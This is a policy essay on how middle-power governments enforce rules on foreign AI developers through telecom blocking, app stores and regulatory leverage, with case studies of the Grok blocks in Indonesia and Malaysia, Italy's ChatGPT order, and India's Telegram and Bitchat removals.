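# Where states without frontier AI labs can enforce rules on advanced AI

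## What does a state need before it can enforce a rule on a foreign AI company?

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People use these models almost everywhere, and many other governments now write rules for them, for example on what a chatbot may show a child or what a company must report after a serious failure. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia have no frontier developer at home to inspect or shut down. When a foreign developer ignores their rules, their governments have to act on something inside their own territory: a telecom operator, an app store, a bank, a data center, the developer's local office, or the businesses that buy the product. Some of these let a government achieve much more than others.

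Writers on AI policy often call countries without frontier AI labs middle powers, though they define the term differently. Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses it for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, deployment and governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a country's position rather than its ambitions. A middle power in this sense hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate at the point where a model gets its capabilities, but its market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how companies deploy models. Both Kenya and Japan qualify. This second definition is more useful for studying enforcement, because the regulator's main difficulty is that the company is in another country.

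France and Canada are borderline cases. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release their own general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count the two countries as middle powers because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations by July 30, 2026. That is the threshold for a frontier model in a 2025 California law. France therefore has a domestic model developer it can regulate, but OpenAI is still a foreign company there. France would leave the group if Mistral trained a model above the threshold.

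### The path of one request

An AI service depends on a chain of layers called the AI stack. *India AI Stack* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, divides the stack into five layers: applications, models, computing power, data centers and networks, and energy. That division suits a government deciding where to invest, but one that wants to enforce a rule needs to divide the user's end more finely, because that is where it finds people it can give orders to.

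Suppose an accountant in São Paulo asks ChatGPT a question on a phone, using an account their employer pays for. The app came from Apple's or Google's store, and the employer paid through a bank or card network. The stores and payment firms don't transmit the question, but without them most people would have no app and no paid account. Brazil could order the store's local company to withdraw the app, banks to refuse the payments, or the employer to stop using the service.

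The accountant's question leaves the phone over a mobile network. The operator's equipment looks up the service's address and forwards the encrypted traffic. The operator can usually tell which service the phone is contacting, but not what the accountant asked. Operators are the easiest party for the state to order because they hold state licenses. The state usually orders network blocking, which means the operator must stop traffic to a named service.

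A chatbot request may also pass through a content delivery network, a set of machines in many countries that stand between users and a company's servers. OpenAI's July 2026 list of the outside firms that handle data for its business products includes Cloudflare, which runs such a network. Cloudflare processes each request at the data center closest to the user, which for someone in São Paulo is probably in Brazil. Prince (2025), Cloudflare's chief executive, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the user's encrypted connection ends at Cloudflare's machines. Their software screens the request for attacks and bots, then either answers from a stored copy or fetches the answer from the customer's own servers. In November 2025, a fault in one file used for the bot screening stopped much of that traffic. ChatGPT went down, Claude reportedly had trouble too, and SiliconANGLE's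 *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) put the disruption at about five and a half hours. A government with authority over the local Cloudflare site could therefore interrupt a chatbot, but it would not find the model there. Delivery networks shorten the trip, but *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) points out that the core processing stays on remote servers.

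Behind the delivery network, OpenAI's own systems check the login and decide where to send the question. At this layer, Brazil would direct its order to a local subsidiary (a company registered in Brazil and owned by the foreign parent) or a legal representative (a person or firm in the country who can receive orders and answer for the parent). OpenAI's list includes affiliates that support these products in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Japan, but none in Brazil, although a subsidiary that only handles sales might not need to appear.

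Then a model on rented servers produces the answer, a step called inference. OpenAI lists Microsoft as a cloud host with processing in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and Oracle as one with processing in Brazil and Malaysia. But a question asked in Brazil may not be answered on servers there, where the government could send an inspector. *HACO* (2026) documents that Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, two services through which businesses rent models, both offer settings that can route a request to regions around the world. According to *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers guaranteed in-region inference only to eligible enterprise and education customers, and only in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Even then, login and routing may still happen elsewhere.

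The answer then travels back along the same route, passing no one in Brazil who could change the model. OpenAI set the model's capabilities earlier, in training, and only people who work for OpenAI can alter them.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers separate the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. Brazil's congress can pass a law that covers any model Brazilians use, wherever the company is, but Brazilian police cannot enter a data center in Texas without American consent, and a court abroad will seldom collect another country's regulatory fine. Most states can tax what a company sells inside their borders, so Schwab and colleagues go slightly too far when they describe middle powers as governing companies they "cannot license or tax". Their description is about right for everything that happens before a model goes on sale.

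In practice, a state can have one of the two powers without the other. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and the duties fell mostly on those whom agencies could already reach, such as platforms, purchasers and supervised financial firms. A rule's wording can matter less than the state's leverage over those it addresses. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued AI guidance that is formally non-binding, but banks treat it as law because they risk losing their licenses if they ignore it.

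A state therefore needs a person, an asset or a stream of traffic within its reach, and an agency with the legal power and the skill to act on it. It also has to be willing to inconvenience its own residents, who lose the service along with the company. How much of this it needs depends on what it wants, and governments want at least four different things:

- **Removing a service.** Telecom operators and app stores can do much of this without the developer's cooperation.
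- **Changing a service**, for instance by adding an age check or a filter. Only the developer can do this, but it can often do it for one country and leave the rest of the world alone.
- **Collecting a fine.** This takes assets in the country, or someone there who owes the company money.
- **Delaying or preventing a model's release.** A company can meet a purely local demand by geoblocking, that is, by withholding the model from that one country. A delay everywhere is another matter, because the decision sits with executives abroad and every market pays for it.

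A state that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the others. For example, a government that can take a chatbot off every phone in the country within a day may have no influence over when the company releases its next model.

### Chokepoints

An established theory, which Farrell and Newman (2019) call weaponized interdependence, explains when control over one point in a network gives a state power over others. They argue that global networks for money and information tend to develop a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions. Its users grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over such a hub can deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect") and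 read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

Besides having the hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to gather information and to cut other countries off, but that the United States could use the internet only to gather information, because it had no domestic institutions for cutting countries off. With frontier models, the United States has been able to cut off foreign access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users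 from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

Middle powers mostly lack a hub of that kind. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along the stack with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both under the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100. The lithography machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, because only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a chokepoint also depends on how long customers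 would need to switch or to build a substitute. By that standard, the upstream layers look even stronger and chatbots weaker, because a new lithography industry would take many years to build, while a chatbot user can try a rival the same day.

Brazil and India instead have something closer to what Farrell and Newman call market power, the ability to bargain with access to one's own buyers. A national telecom network is a hub for the people who connect through it, and the government can use it to deny access and, to some extent, to gather information. But this reaches only the company's business in that country. Easy switching between chatbots helps the government a little, because residents can do without any one of them. That makes a threat to block one more believable, and a blocked company loses customers to its competitors.

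### When a company gives in

If the threat is mainly a loss of local business, a rough calculation shows when complying is cheaper than refusing. A company that cares only about money complies when

q × [(1 − e) × R × T + F] > C

Here q is the chance that the state carries out its threat, and e is the share of use that evades the measure, for instance through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to connect from another country. R is the company's monthly revenue from the country, and T is the number of months the measure lasts. F is the fines and assets the state can collect, and C is the cost of complying.

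In a hypothetical country, a foreign AI company earns $10 million a month. It sees a 50 percent chance that the government will block its service for three months, expects 30 percent of use to continue despite the block, and has $5 million within the government's reach. The block would cost it 0.7 × $10 million × 3, or $21 million. Adding the $5 million gives $26 million, and multiplying by the 50 percent chance gives an expected loss of $13 million. That is enough to win a product change that costs $5 million, but far too little to win a delay to a global launch that would cost $200 million. To win the delay with the other numbers unchanged, the government would have to threaten a block of more than four and a half years.

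The company would refuse even the $5 million change only if evasion passed 83 percent, so a state can still win small changes with a block that many users evade. For large changes, C outweighs the other numbers, and it depends on whether a demand applies to the model or only to the material around it. Schwab and colleagues report two opposed views on this. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can easily adapt AI compliance to each country by keeping the same trained model everywhere and varying only the risk assessments and disclosures that go with it. Iradukunda (2025) argues, in effect, that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost more than one standard for all. Both can be right about different demands. A disclosure rule costs little to satisfy in one country, while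 a rule about what a model can do may force the company to choose between changing the model for everyone and leaving the market.

The calculation leaves out a good deal. R is revenue, so it overstates the loss by whatever the company saves on servers during a block, and understates it if customers who switch to a rival never return. R is also small for a country with many free users and few paying ones, even though a company may value that country highly as a future market. Concern for its reputation could make a company more likely to comply, if it doesn't want to look lawless, or less likely, if it doesn't want to look like a censor. The developer's home government may press the state to drop its threat, which lowers q. And q probably falls as a country comes to depend on the service, so the countries where a company earns the most may also be the least willing to block it.

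Precedent may be the largest omission. A company that gives in to one government can expect the same request from others, and it may refuse a $5 million change because it expects to have to make twenty of them. Having many countries ask can help the states when the company has to meet the demand only once. A global delay costs $200 million however many countries ask for it, and if sixteen countries like the invented one made the same threat together, the company would stand to lose $208 million by refusing.

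## Can telecom operators keep an AI service out of a country?

Telecom operators can usually cut off a chatbot's own website within days of an order. In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. Some people could still reach Grok during both blocks. Each government lifted its block within about three weeks, after assurances from X Corp, the Musk company that runs the social network X.

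### How operators block a service

When someone opens a chatbot's website, their phone first uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the site's numerical internet address, usually on a server that belongs to their telecom operator. The easiest way for the operator to block the site is to add its name to a list, so that the server returns a false address or none. Users can get around this in a minute by switching to a DNS server run by Google or Cloudflare. In September 2024, Malaysia's regulator told operators to redirect lookups meant for such outside servers to the operators' own servers, but the government dropped the plan within days, after public protest.

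Operators can also discard all traffic to a numerical address. Users can't get around this by switching DNS servers, but it can also block unrelated websites, which often share one address, especially behind a delivery network such as Cloudflare's. In April 2018, the Russian regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram this way. Telegram kept moving between addresses rented from Amazon and Google, so Roskomnadzor blocked more than 15 million of them. Online shops and games stopped working while Telegram stayed available, and Russia gave up in 2020.

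Operators can block more precisely by inspecting the connection data. A browser normally sends the site's name just before encryption begins. Antipov (2026) explains in *В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT* that filtering equipment can read the name and break the connection without affecting other sites at the same address. Switching DNS servers does not help here either, because the break comes after the lookup. A newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name. States can respond by breaking every connection that uses the standard, as Russia began doing to sites behind Cloudflare in November 2024, but that again blocks sites that were not the target.

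These methods work on whole services or addresses, so an operator can't stop only requests to undress someone in a photo.

In Indonesia and Malaysia, authorities tell operators what to block, and the operators block it using their own equipment. Under a 2019 law, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, has its own filtering devices inside operators' networks, so it can change a block without involving the operators or telling the public. How quickly a country can block a service depends mostly on its experience with blocking. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, points out that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had all restricted platforms before, over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and routines when a new kind of harm appeared.

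### Indonesia

Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 requires any private company that runs an online service for Indonesians to register with the communications ministry, even if it has no office in the country, and lets the ministry have unregistered services blocked. Google and Meta registered shortly before the deadline in July 2022. On July 30, the ministry blocked several services that hadn't registered, including PayPal, the game store Steam, and Yahoo. The PayPal block cut freelancers and small businesses off from their money, so the ministry reopened PayPal for five days to let them withdraw it. All three companies registered within about a week. Registering is a small burden for a company, so even a short block made it worthwhile.

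On January 7, 2026, Alexander Sabar, the Indonesian official in charge of supervising digital space, said that Grok had no specific safeguards against making pornography from people's personal photos. Three days later the minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government was temporarily cutting off access to the Grok app. The legal basis was Article 9 of the 2020 regulation. Mediana (2026) reports in *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?* that the article obliges every operator of an online service to ensure that its system doesn't contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. The word "facilitate" probably matters most for AI, because it can cover a tool that makes an illegal image as well as a site that hosts one.

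When the ministry announced the block, Meutya didn't specify which Grok services it covered or how long it would last, according to Ashri (2026), *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia*. Grok has its own website and app, but it also answers questions inside X. Reporters at the newspaper Kompas tried Grok at 7 a.m. on January 12, two days after the announcement, and it answered on both its website and X. They found that only paying X subscribers could freely make or edit images, but X had imposed that limit itself on January 9, the day before the block, according to Ang (2026), *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*.

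Ashri suggests that the block was still too new to reach everyone and that some people were using VPNs. Either could explain why the website still opened. Grok still worked inside X because the user's phone connects to X, so an operator that blocks only Grok's own address doesn't block it there. Many users also complained that direct messages on X had stopped working, and some had trouble posting comments. An overly broad filter could have caused this, but so could an unrelated fault at X.

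To stop Grok inside X, the ministry would have had to either block X entirely or get X Corp to switch Grok off for Indonesian users. X had 25.2 million accounts in Indonesia in early 2025, its third-largest national total. The ministry called in X's managers to explain themselves and kept the block in place while it negotiated. The registration rule was useful again here, because X Corp was already a registered provider and had accepted duties under Indonesian law. On January 26 Meutya told a parliamentary commission that Grok was still blocked and under administrative sanctions. Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026) quotes her as saying the ministry was "awaiting certainty of compliance".

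On February 1, after blocking Grok for 22 days, the ministry announced that it was restoring access on conditions. X Corp had written to the minister describing its measures. RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026), based on the ministry's press release, lists them as stronger technical protections, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents. Sabar called the letter "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" and promised that the ministry would keep verifying and testing the measures X claimed to have taken. He also warned, according to the Indonesian state news agency ANTARA, that the ministry would ban Grok again if it found violations.

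The ministry described those measures only in broad categories. It didn't specify how often Grok must refuse forbidden requests, when the first test would take place or what result would bring back the block. It doesn't appear to have published any test results since.

### Malaysia

Before blocking Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent X Corp and xAI formal notices on January 3 and 8. It demanded safeguards against content that might break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and offensive material sent online. In its replies of January 7 and 9, X Corp relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator objected that user reports did nothing about risks that came from the tool's design (Wong, 2026, *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*). MCMC announced the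 block on January 11.

Malaysia was clearer than Indonesia about what it was blocking. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil said the restriction applied only to Grok, not to all of X, Bernama (2026) reported on January 13. He later told Parliament that the regulator had directed internet providers to restrict Grok's website and mobile app, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

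Malaysia's order blocked Grok's website and app but not the copy of Grok inside X, which had produced many of the offending images. TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk's Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) reported that after providers imposed the block, the chatbot still answered inside X, both in the phone app and in a browser. When asked why, Grok's answer was a VPN, and the article suggested that a different DNS server could also be the reason. A chatbot isn't a reliable source on how its own traffic is routed, and the scope of the order explains the result without a VPN or a different DNS server.

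The block still led to a meeting with X. MCMC issued further guidance on January 16, and on January 21 Fahmi met X's representatives, who told him that the necessary measures were in place. The next day he told Parliament that people could no longer use Grok to make sexually explicit images. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that MCMC lifted the restriction on January 23, after 12 days. It had acted on X's explanations and "initial confirmations", according to The Vibes, and said it would keep monitoring. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) notes that the regulator did not say which measures X had taken. The Philippines' ban was shorter, lasting from January 16 to January 21, according to the trade publication ContentAsia.

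Malaysia doesn't appear to have published any tests either, so the public evidence that X kept its promises comes mostly from X. An agency could check fairly easily by sending Grok the same few hundred forbidden requests every month from ordinary local accounts, including through X, and publishing how many it refused. Without such tests, a government can't tell whether its threat to block again still has any effect.

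It is also hard to say how much of X's response these blocks caused, because complaints had also come from the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and France (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The blocks clearly got X's attention and, in Indonesia, a written commitment that the ministry can cite against the company later.

### Italy got changes without using operators

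Three years earlier, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had obtained more specific changes from OpenAI without giving an order to any telecom operator. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI told people too little about the data it collected, had no clear legal basis for training models on that data, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI complied by geoblocking ChatGPT.

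In April the Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do to return, with deadlines. ChatGPT came back on April 28, after OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and an age confirmation step for Italian users. Anyone could check for these changes, which is much harder with a promise of "stronger technical protections".

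Italy could also rely on the European Union's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Any other EU authority could have issued the same order, because OpenAI had no European base at the time. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became that base in February 2024, so Ireland's regulator now leads most cases against the company. Italy would need an emergency procedure to issue such an order today.

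The Garante's fine did not hold up as well as the product changes it obtained. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, and only Italy's highest court can review that ruling. The Garante got the product changes in four weeks because OpenAI wanted to resume service in Italy. It imposed the fine 20 months later, when OpenAI had much less reason to hurry.

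### Russia and ChatGPT

OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in Russia. Until September 2026, a Russian user could connect to chatgpt.com, but OpenAI's servers recognized the Russian IP address and returned an error. AndroidInsider.ru's *Что стало с приложением ChatGPT на Android после блокировки в России* (2026) reports that on September 6, many users' connections began to fail before reaching OpenAI. Complaints came from 27 regions, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026), and OpenAI reported no general outage.

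Staff at Comss, a Russian technology site, tested the connection from five points in the country. It failed each time while the device was setting up encryption. Connections to other names on the same server, including openai.com, went through. Filtering by site name would produce this pattern, whereas blocking the server's numerical address would have stopped the other names too. Antipov, however, argues that without reproducible measurements or an official statement, nobody can say what the mechanism was or who was responsible. Roskomnadzor had announced nothing. AndroidInsider.ru's editors also kept using the app through a private DNS server, which shouldn't bypass filtering by site name, so the filtering may have varied between networks or the app may have used other addresses.

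Access to ChatGPT in Russia returned after a few hours, according to BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026). The state may have caused the outage, perhaps as a test, or equipment may have failed. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because the regulator can operate the filters itself. This secrecy is a drawback for a government that wants something from the developer, because an unannounced block gives the company nothing to comply with. Indonesia, by contrast, told X Corp what it had done and what would end the restriction.

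OpenAI's own restrictions seem to have caused Russian users more trouble than the September failures did. Many bought access from resellers, who sold places in team subscriptions, API keys and ready-made accounts. In May, www1.ru's *The Game is Over* (2026) reported that resale had almost stopped and prices had risen several times over because OpenAI had become better at detecting suspicious sessions, devices and locations. The claim comes from a Telegram channel, so it is weak evidence for the size of the change. Better detection is a plausible cause, though, because OpenAI, unlike a telecom operator, sees the account, the payment card and the device.

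### Who gets around a block

Governments and companies both need to know how much use continues despite a block, which is *e* in the calculation of when a company gives in. Few people have measured this well for AI services. VPN companies reported sign-ups at many times the normal rate after Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X in 2024, but if few people had VPNs before, even a large increase can still leave most people without access.

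Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools to get around blocks increased, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The drop in output is somewhat doubtful, because a later paper by the same economists, with more than 36,000 users, found no such general fall and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more. The rise in evasion is consistent with other research.

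In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a program to recognize the words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, and ran it on research papers posted online before peer review. They estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of the papers by August 2023. Use was higher in countries where OpenAI didn't offer the service, including China and Russia, than where it did, and the gap appeared before Chinese alternatives were widely available. Scientists are an extreme case, because many in these countries write in English as a second language and so had a strong reason to get access.

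Most people have a weaker reason to get around a block. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing a free tool for bypassing China's internet filters, and nearly half never used it. The study was about news, not chatbots, but it shows that making evasion free and easy isn't enough if people have little interest in the blocked content. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch to a rival that still works. Trajano warns that users may also move to services with weaker safeguards, which could leave them less protected than before the block.

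A business such as a bank can't build its customer service on a connection that breaks its supplier's terms or its own government's order. It needs a contract, invoices, someone to call when the service fails, and access that works every day. VPNs don't reliably provide that access, even when they are legal. OpenAI's *Some users may experience issues accessing the ChatGPT website on VPN* (2026) records a partial outage on April 7, 2026, in which some people using VPNs had trouble reaching ChatGPT's website. It took 82 minutes from investigation to recovery, which may be too long for a call center. Corporate accounts also attract more attention from the developer. Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, said in October 2026 that some corporate users of Claude in Russia had already lost access, as Верпета (2026) reports in *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян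 в ChatGPT и Claude*. His company sells its own AI services, so he has some interest in saying this.

This means that *e* should measure the share of revenue that survives a block, not the share of users. In the earlier hypothetical country, an AI company earns $10 million a month. Suppose businesses pay 80 percent of it. If 60 percent of consumer revenue and 10 percent of business revenue survive a block, total evasion is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10, or 20 percent. A three-month block would then cost the company $24 million, even if most of its individual users never lost the service. The chatbot would still look popular, so reporters could easily claim that the block doesn't work.

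Blocking a chatbot's website does not cut off the many businesses whose own software reaches the model through an API at a different address, sometimes from servers in another country. A government that wants to reduce the company's revenue therefore has to identify and block the API too, which breaks every local product built on it.

### Satellite internet

A satellite company that wants to sell openly in a country needs a license and permission to use radio frequencies. The state can therefore give it the same blocking orders as any other operator, even though satellite connections can bypass the country's telecom networks. Starlink, the largest such service, has held licenses in Malaysia since 2023 and Indonesia since 2024. It first refused to block X in Brazil in 2024, but did so within days.

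Smuggled equipment is harder to control. Many Iranians have used Starlink terminals without their government's permission, and Iran has responded by jamming signals and criminalizing use of the service. People take those risks when the state shuts down the whole internet, but few would do so for one chatbot, since a terminal costs hundreds of dollars and a VPN costs a few dollars a month. Satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones could change this, because nobody would have to smuggle a dish. For now, those services mostly rely on a local mobile operator's frequencies, so the state can still order that operator to block access.

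Grok is an unusual case because Musk controls both its developer, xAI, and Starlink. If Indonesia ordered Starlink to block Grok, he would have more reason to refuse than an ordinary operator would, but Starlink could lose its Indonesian license if he did.

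## What can a government do through app stores and messaging platforms?

Apple and Google run the stores where most phone users outside China get their apps, and they usually remove an app from a country's store when that country's government orders them to. This stops new users from installing a chatbot, but people who already have it can generally keep using it. Millions of people have also used chatbots inside the messaging platform WhatsApp, where its owner, Meta, can decide which AI companies reach them. In 2026, Brazil's competition authority ordered Meta to let rival chatbots stay on WhatsApp.

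### How a store removes an app

Every Apple or Google store account is tied to one country, and its owner sees that country's version of the store, called a storefront. Developers choose the countries in which they offer an app. When a government orders a removal, the store takes the app off only that country's storefront, so Apple can comply with an order from India without changing anything for users in France.

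When a store removes an app, installed copies stay on people's phones but stop receiving updates. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores for almost four weeks in early 2025, and people who already had the app could use it for nearly all of that time. A chatbot app could keep working just as long, because it mostly passes questions to the developer's servers and displays the answers. It fails only when the developer changes the servers in a way old versions can't handle, or when telecom operators block the connection. The chatbot's website also stays up, as DeepSeek's did when South Korea had the Chinese chatbot's app removed from stores in 2025.

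People who don't have the app yet can try to get it by switching their account to another country, but Apple requires a payment method from that country, which stops many people. Android users have an easier option because they can download the app's installation file from a website. iPhone users mostly can't do this, although Apple allows rival app stores in the European Union and Japan. In December 2025 it agreed to allow them in Brazil too, in a settlement with the competition authority, CADE, which gives the Brazilian government more stores to send orders to. Google, by contrast, announced new restrictions for most Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. From September 2026, these phones would accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity with Google, including apps from outside its store, unless users followed a slower procedure to install unverified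 ones. Governments could then ask Google to act against apps outside its own store.

India provides the best evidence on how much removing apps from stores achieves by itself. It banned 59 Chinese apps in June 2020, and by November the total was 220. Gosain's *App Servers not ISPs are Blocking App Usage in India* describes how researchers used other websites to install 160 apps that were missing from the Indian stores. Of these, 136 worked normally. Telecom operators blocked none of the 160, but 23 failed because their own publishers turned away users with Indian internet addresses. A VPN was enough to get past most of these blocks. Seven of the 23, including TikTok, also read the country code on the phone's SIM card, so the researchers had to take the card out as well.

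Gosain can't explain why the developers went on blocking Indian users after India made the ban permanent in January 2021. At first the developers seem to have hoped that complying would get the ban lifted. They enforced it much more thoroughly than the stores did. A developer can shut out users whom neither a store nor a telecom operator can stop, but it has little reason to do so unless it wants to return to the market.

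A state can also support network blocking by having app stores remove the tools that get around it. In January 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps, including Cloudflare's, from their Indian stores after government orders. Brazil's Supreme Court ordered similar removals when it suspended X in 2024, but reversed that part of its order within hours.

### Why Apple and Google usually obey

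Apple reported removing 1,474 apps at governments' demand in 2022, including 1,435 in China and 14 in India. Its rules require developers to follow the law in every country where they offer an app, so Apple can treat a removal as ordinary enforcement of its terms.

The store also loses much less than the developer if an app is removed. Suppose a chatbot's subscriptions bring in $4 million a month through a store in one country, and the store keeps 30 percent. Removing the app for three months costs the store $3.6 million. If the store's owner also sells $100 million of phones there each month, a three-month ban on those sales would cost it $300 million. It should therefore remove the app if it sees more than a 1.2 percent chance that refusing would lead to such a ban. Google sells fewer phones than Apple, but its advertising business gives it a similar reason to stay on good terms with governments.

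Indonesia has shown that a government can stop phone sales. It requires phones sold there to have 40 percent local content, which a company can satisfy by manufacturing locally, developing software or investing in training and research. Apple had chosen to fund academies for software developers. In October 2024 the industry ministry said that Apple had not invested everything it had promised, and withheld the certificate Apple needed to sell the iPhone 16. Travelers could still bring one in for their own use. In November the ministry turned down Apple's offer to invest $100 million. They reached an agreement in February 2025 that the industry minister said included more than $300 million of investment, and sales began on April 11.

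That dispute didn't involve apps, and Apple held out for months because Indonesia was asking for a lot of money and buys relatively few iPhones. Removing one company's chatbot would cost Apple far less, so a government might not need to mention phone sales. A request without a legal penalty is much weaker. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok over Grok's sexual images, arguing that the apps broke the stores' own rules, but both apps stayed in the stores.

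### India's block on Telegram

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government order any intermediary to block public access to online information, on grounds such as national security and public order. Intermediaries include telecom operators, app stores and sites that host software. An intermediary that refuses can face up to seven years in prison. The government can therefore use the same law to send blocking orders to companies at several layers of the AI stack.

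India temporarily restricted Telegram in June 2026, before a repeat of NEET, its national entrance exam for medical schools. The National Testing Agency, which runs the exam, said people were using Telegram channels to spread false claims of leaked papers and to sell students fake access to the questions, and that removing individual channels and bots had not been enough. On the agency's recommendation, the IT ministry ordered the restriction to last until June 22, the day after the exam. Prokerala's *Indian telcos block Telegram; Apple and Google delist app following govt order* (2026) reports that on June 16 the main telecom operators blocked the service, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

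The telecom block probably caused most of the loss of access to Telegram. Telegram's messages pass through its servers, so even an installed app stops working on a phone that can't connect to those servers. The store removal mainly affected people who didn't have Telegram yet and might have used it with a VPN. There were probably few of them, since the block lasted only about a week.

The ministry also ordered Telegram to disable message editing in India until June 30. Authorities said fraudsters had been editing old messages and swapping the attached files without changing the original timestamps. A fraudster could post something harmless before an exam, replace it with the real paper afterwards, and appear to have had the paper before the exam. The order was narrower than the block and would have dealt with the fake evidence directly, but only Telegram could carry it out. An order to disable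 one feature of a chatbot, such as image editing, would also target a specific problem more narrowly than a block, but only the chatbot's provider could carry it out.

### Bitchat

Bitchat is a messaging app developed by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. It sends encrypted messages by Bluetooth between nearby phones, and other phones with the app can pass them on to the recipient. It needs no central server, account or phone number. During student protests in Delhi in July 2026, the authorities cut off mobile internet in the area and protesters used Bitchat to keep in touch.

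Late on July 23, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, told Google to remove Bitchat and two similar apps, Briar and Bridgefy, within three hours. Apple received a notice covering Bitchat and Bridgefy, and GitHub received one covering Bitchat's source code. The Tech Trace's *Edition 28* reports that the government told the companies orally the next day that they didn't need to comply. All the apps stayed available. GitHub had not removed anything, because its policy is to notify account owners first and let them appeal.

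A telecom executive told The Tech Trace that the telecom operators also received orders to block such apps that night and to unblock them the next day. The operators could have done little to enforce a block. They can block a website that offers the app, and they could interfere with the messages that, as the Internet Society notes, Bitchat can also send over the internet when a connection is available. But Bluetooth messages never enter an operator's network. Sinha (2026), in *BitChat-Github Takedown Shows India Redrawing Its Perimeter of Online Control*, argues that the state turned to GitHub because it could no longer control this kind of communication through telecom operators.

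In October, the government went to the app stores again, this time through the IT ministry and with an order under Section 69A. *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on October 3, Dorsey posted a notice in which Apple said it would remove Bitchat from its Indian store. The app stayed in other countries' stores. Developers can also send unfinished versions of an app to testers through Apple's TestFlight service, and *Apple removes Bitchat from India App Store after MeitY order* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that those versions and the public links to them would stop working in India as well. Google also removed Bitchat from its Indian store.

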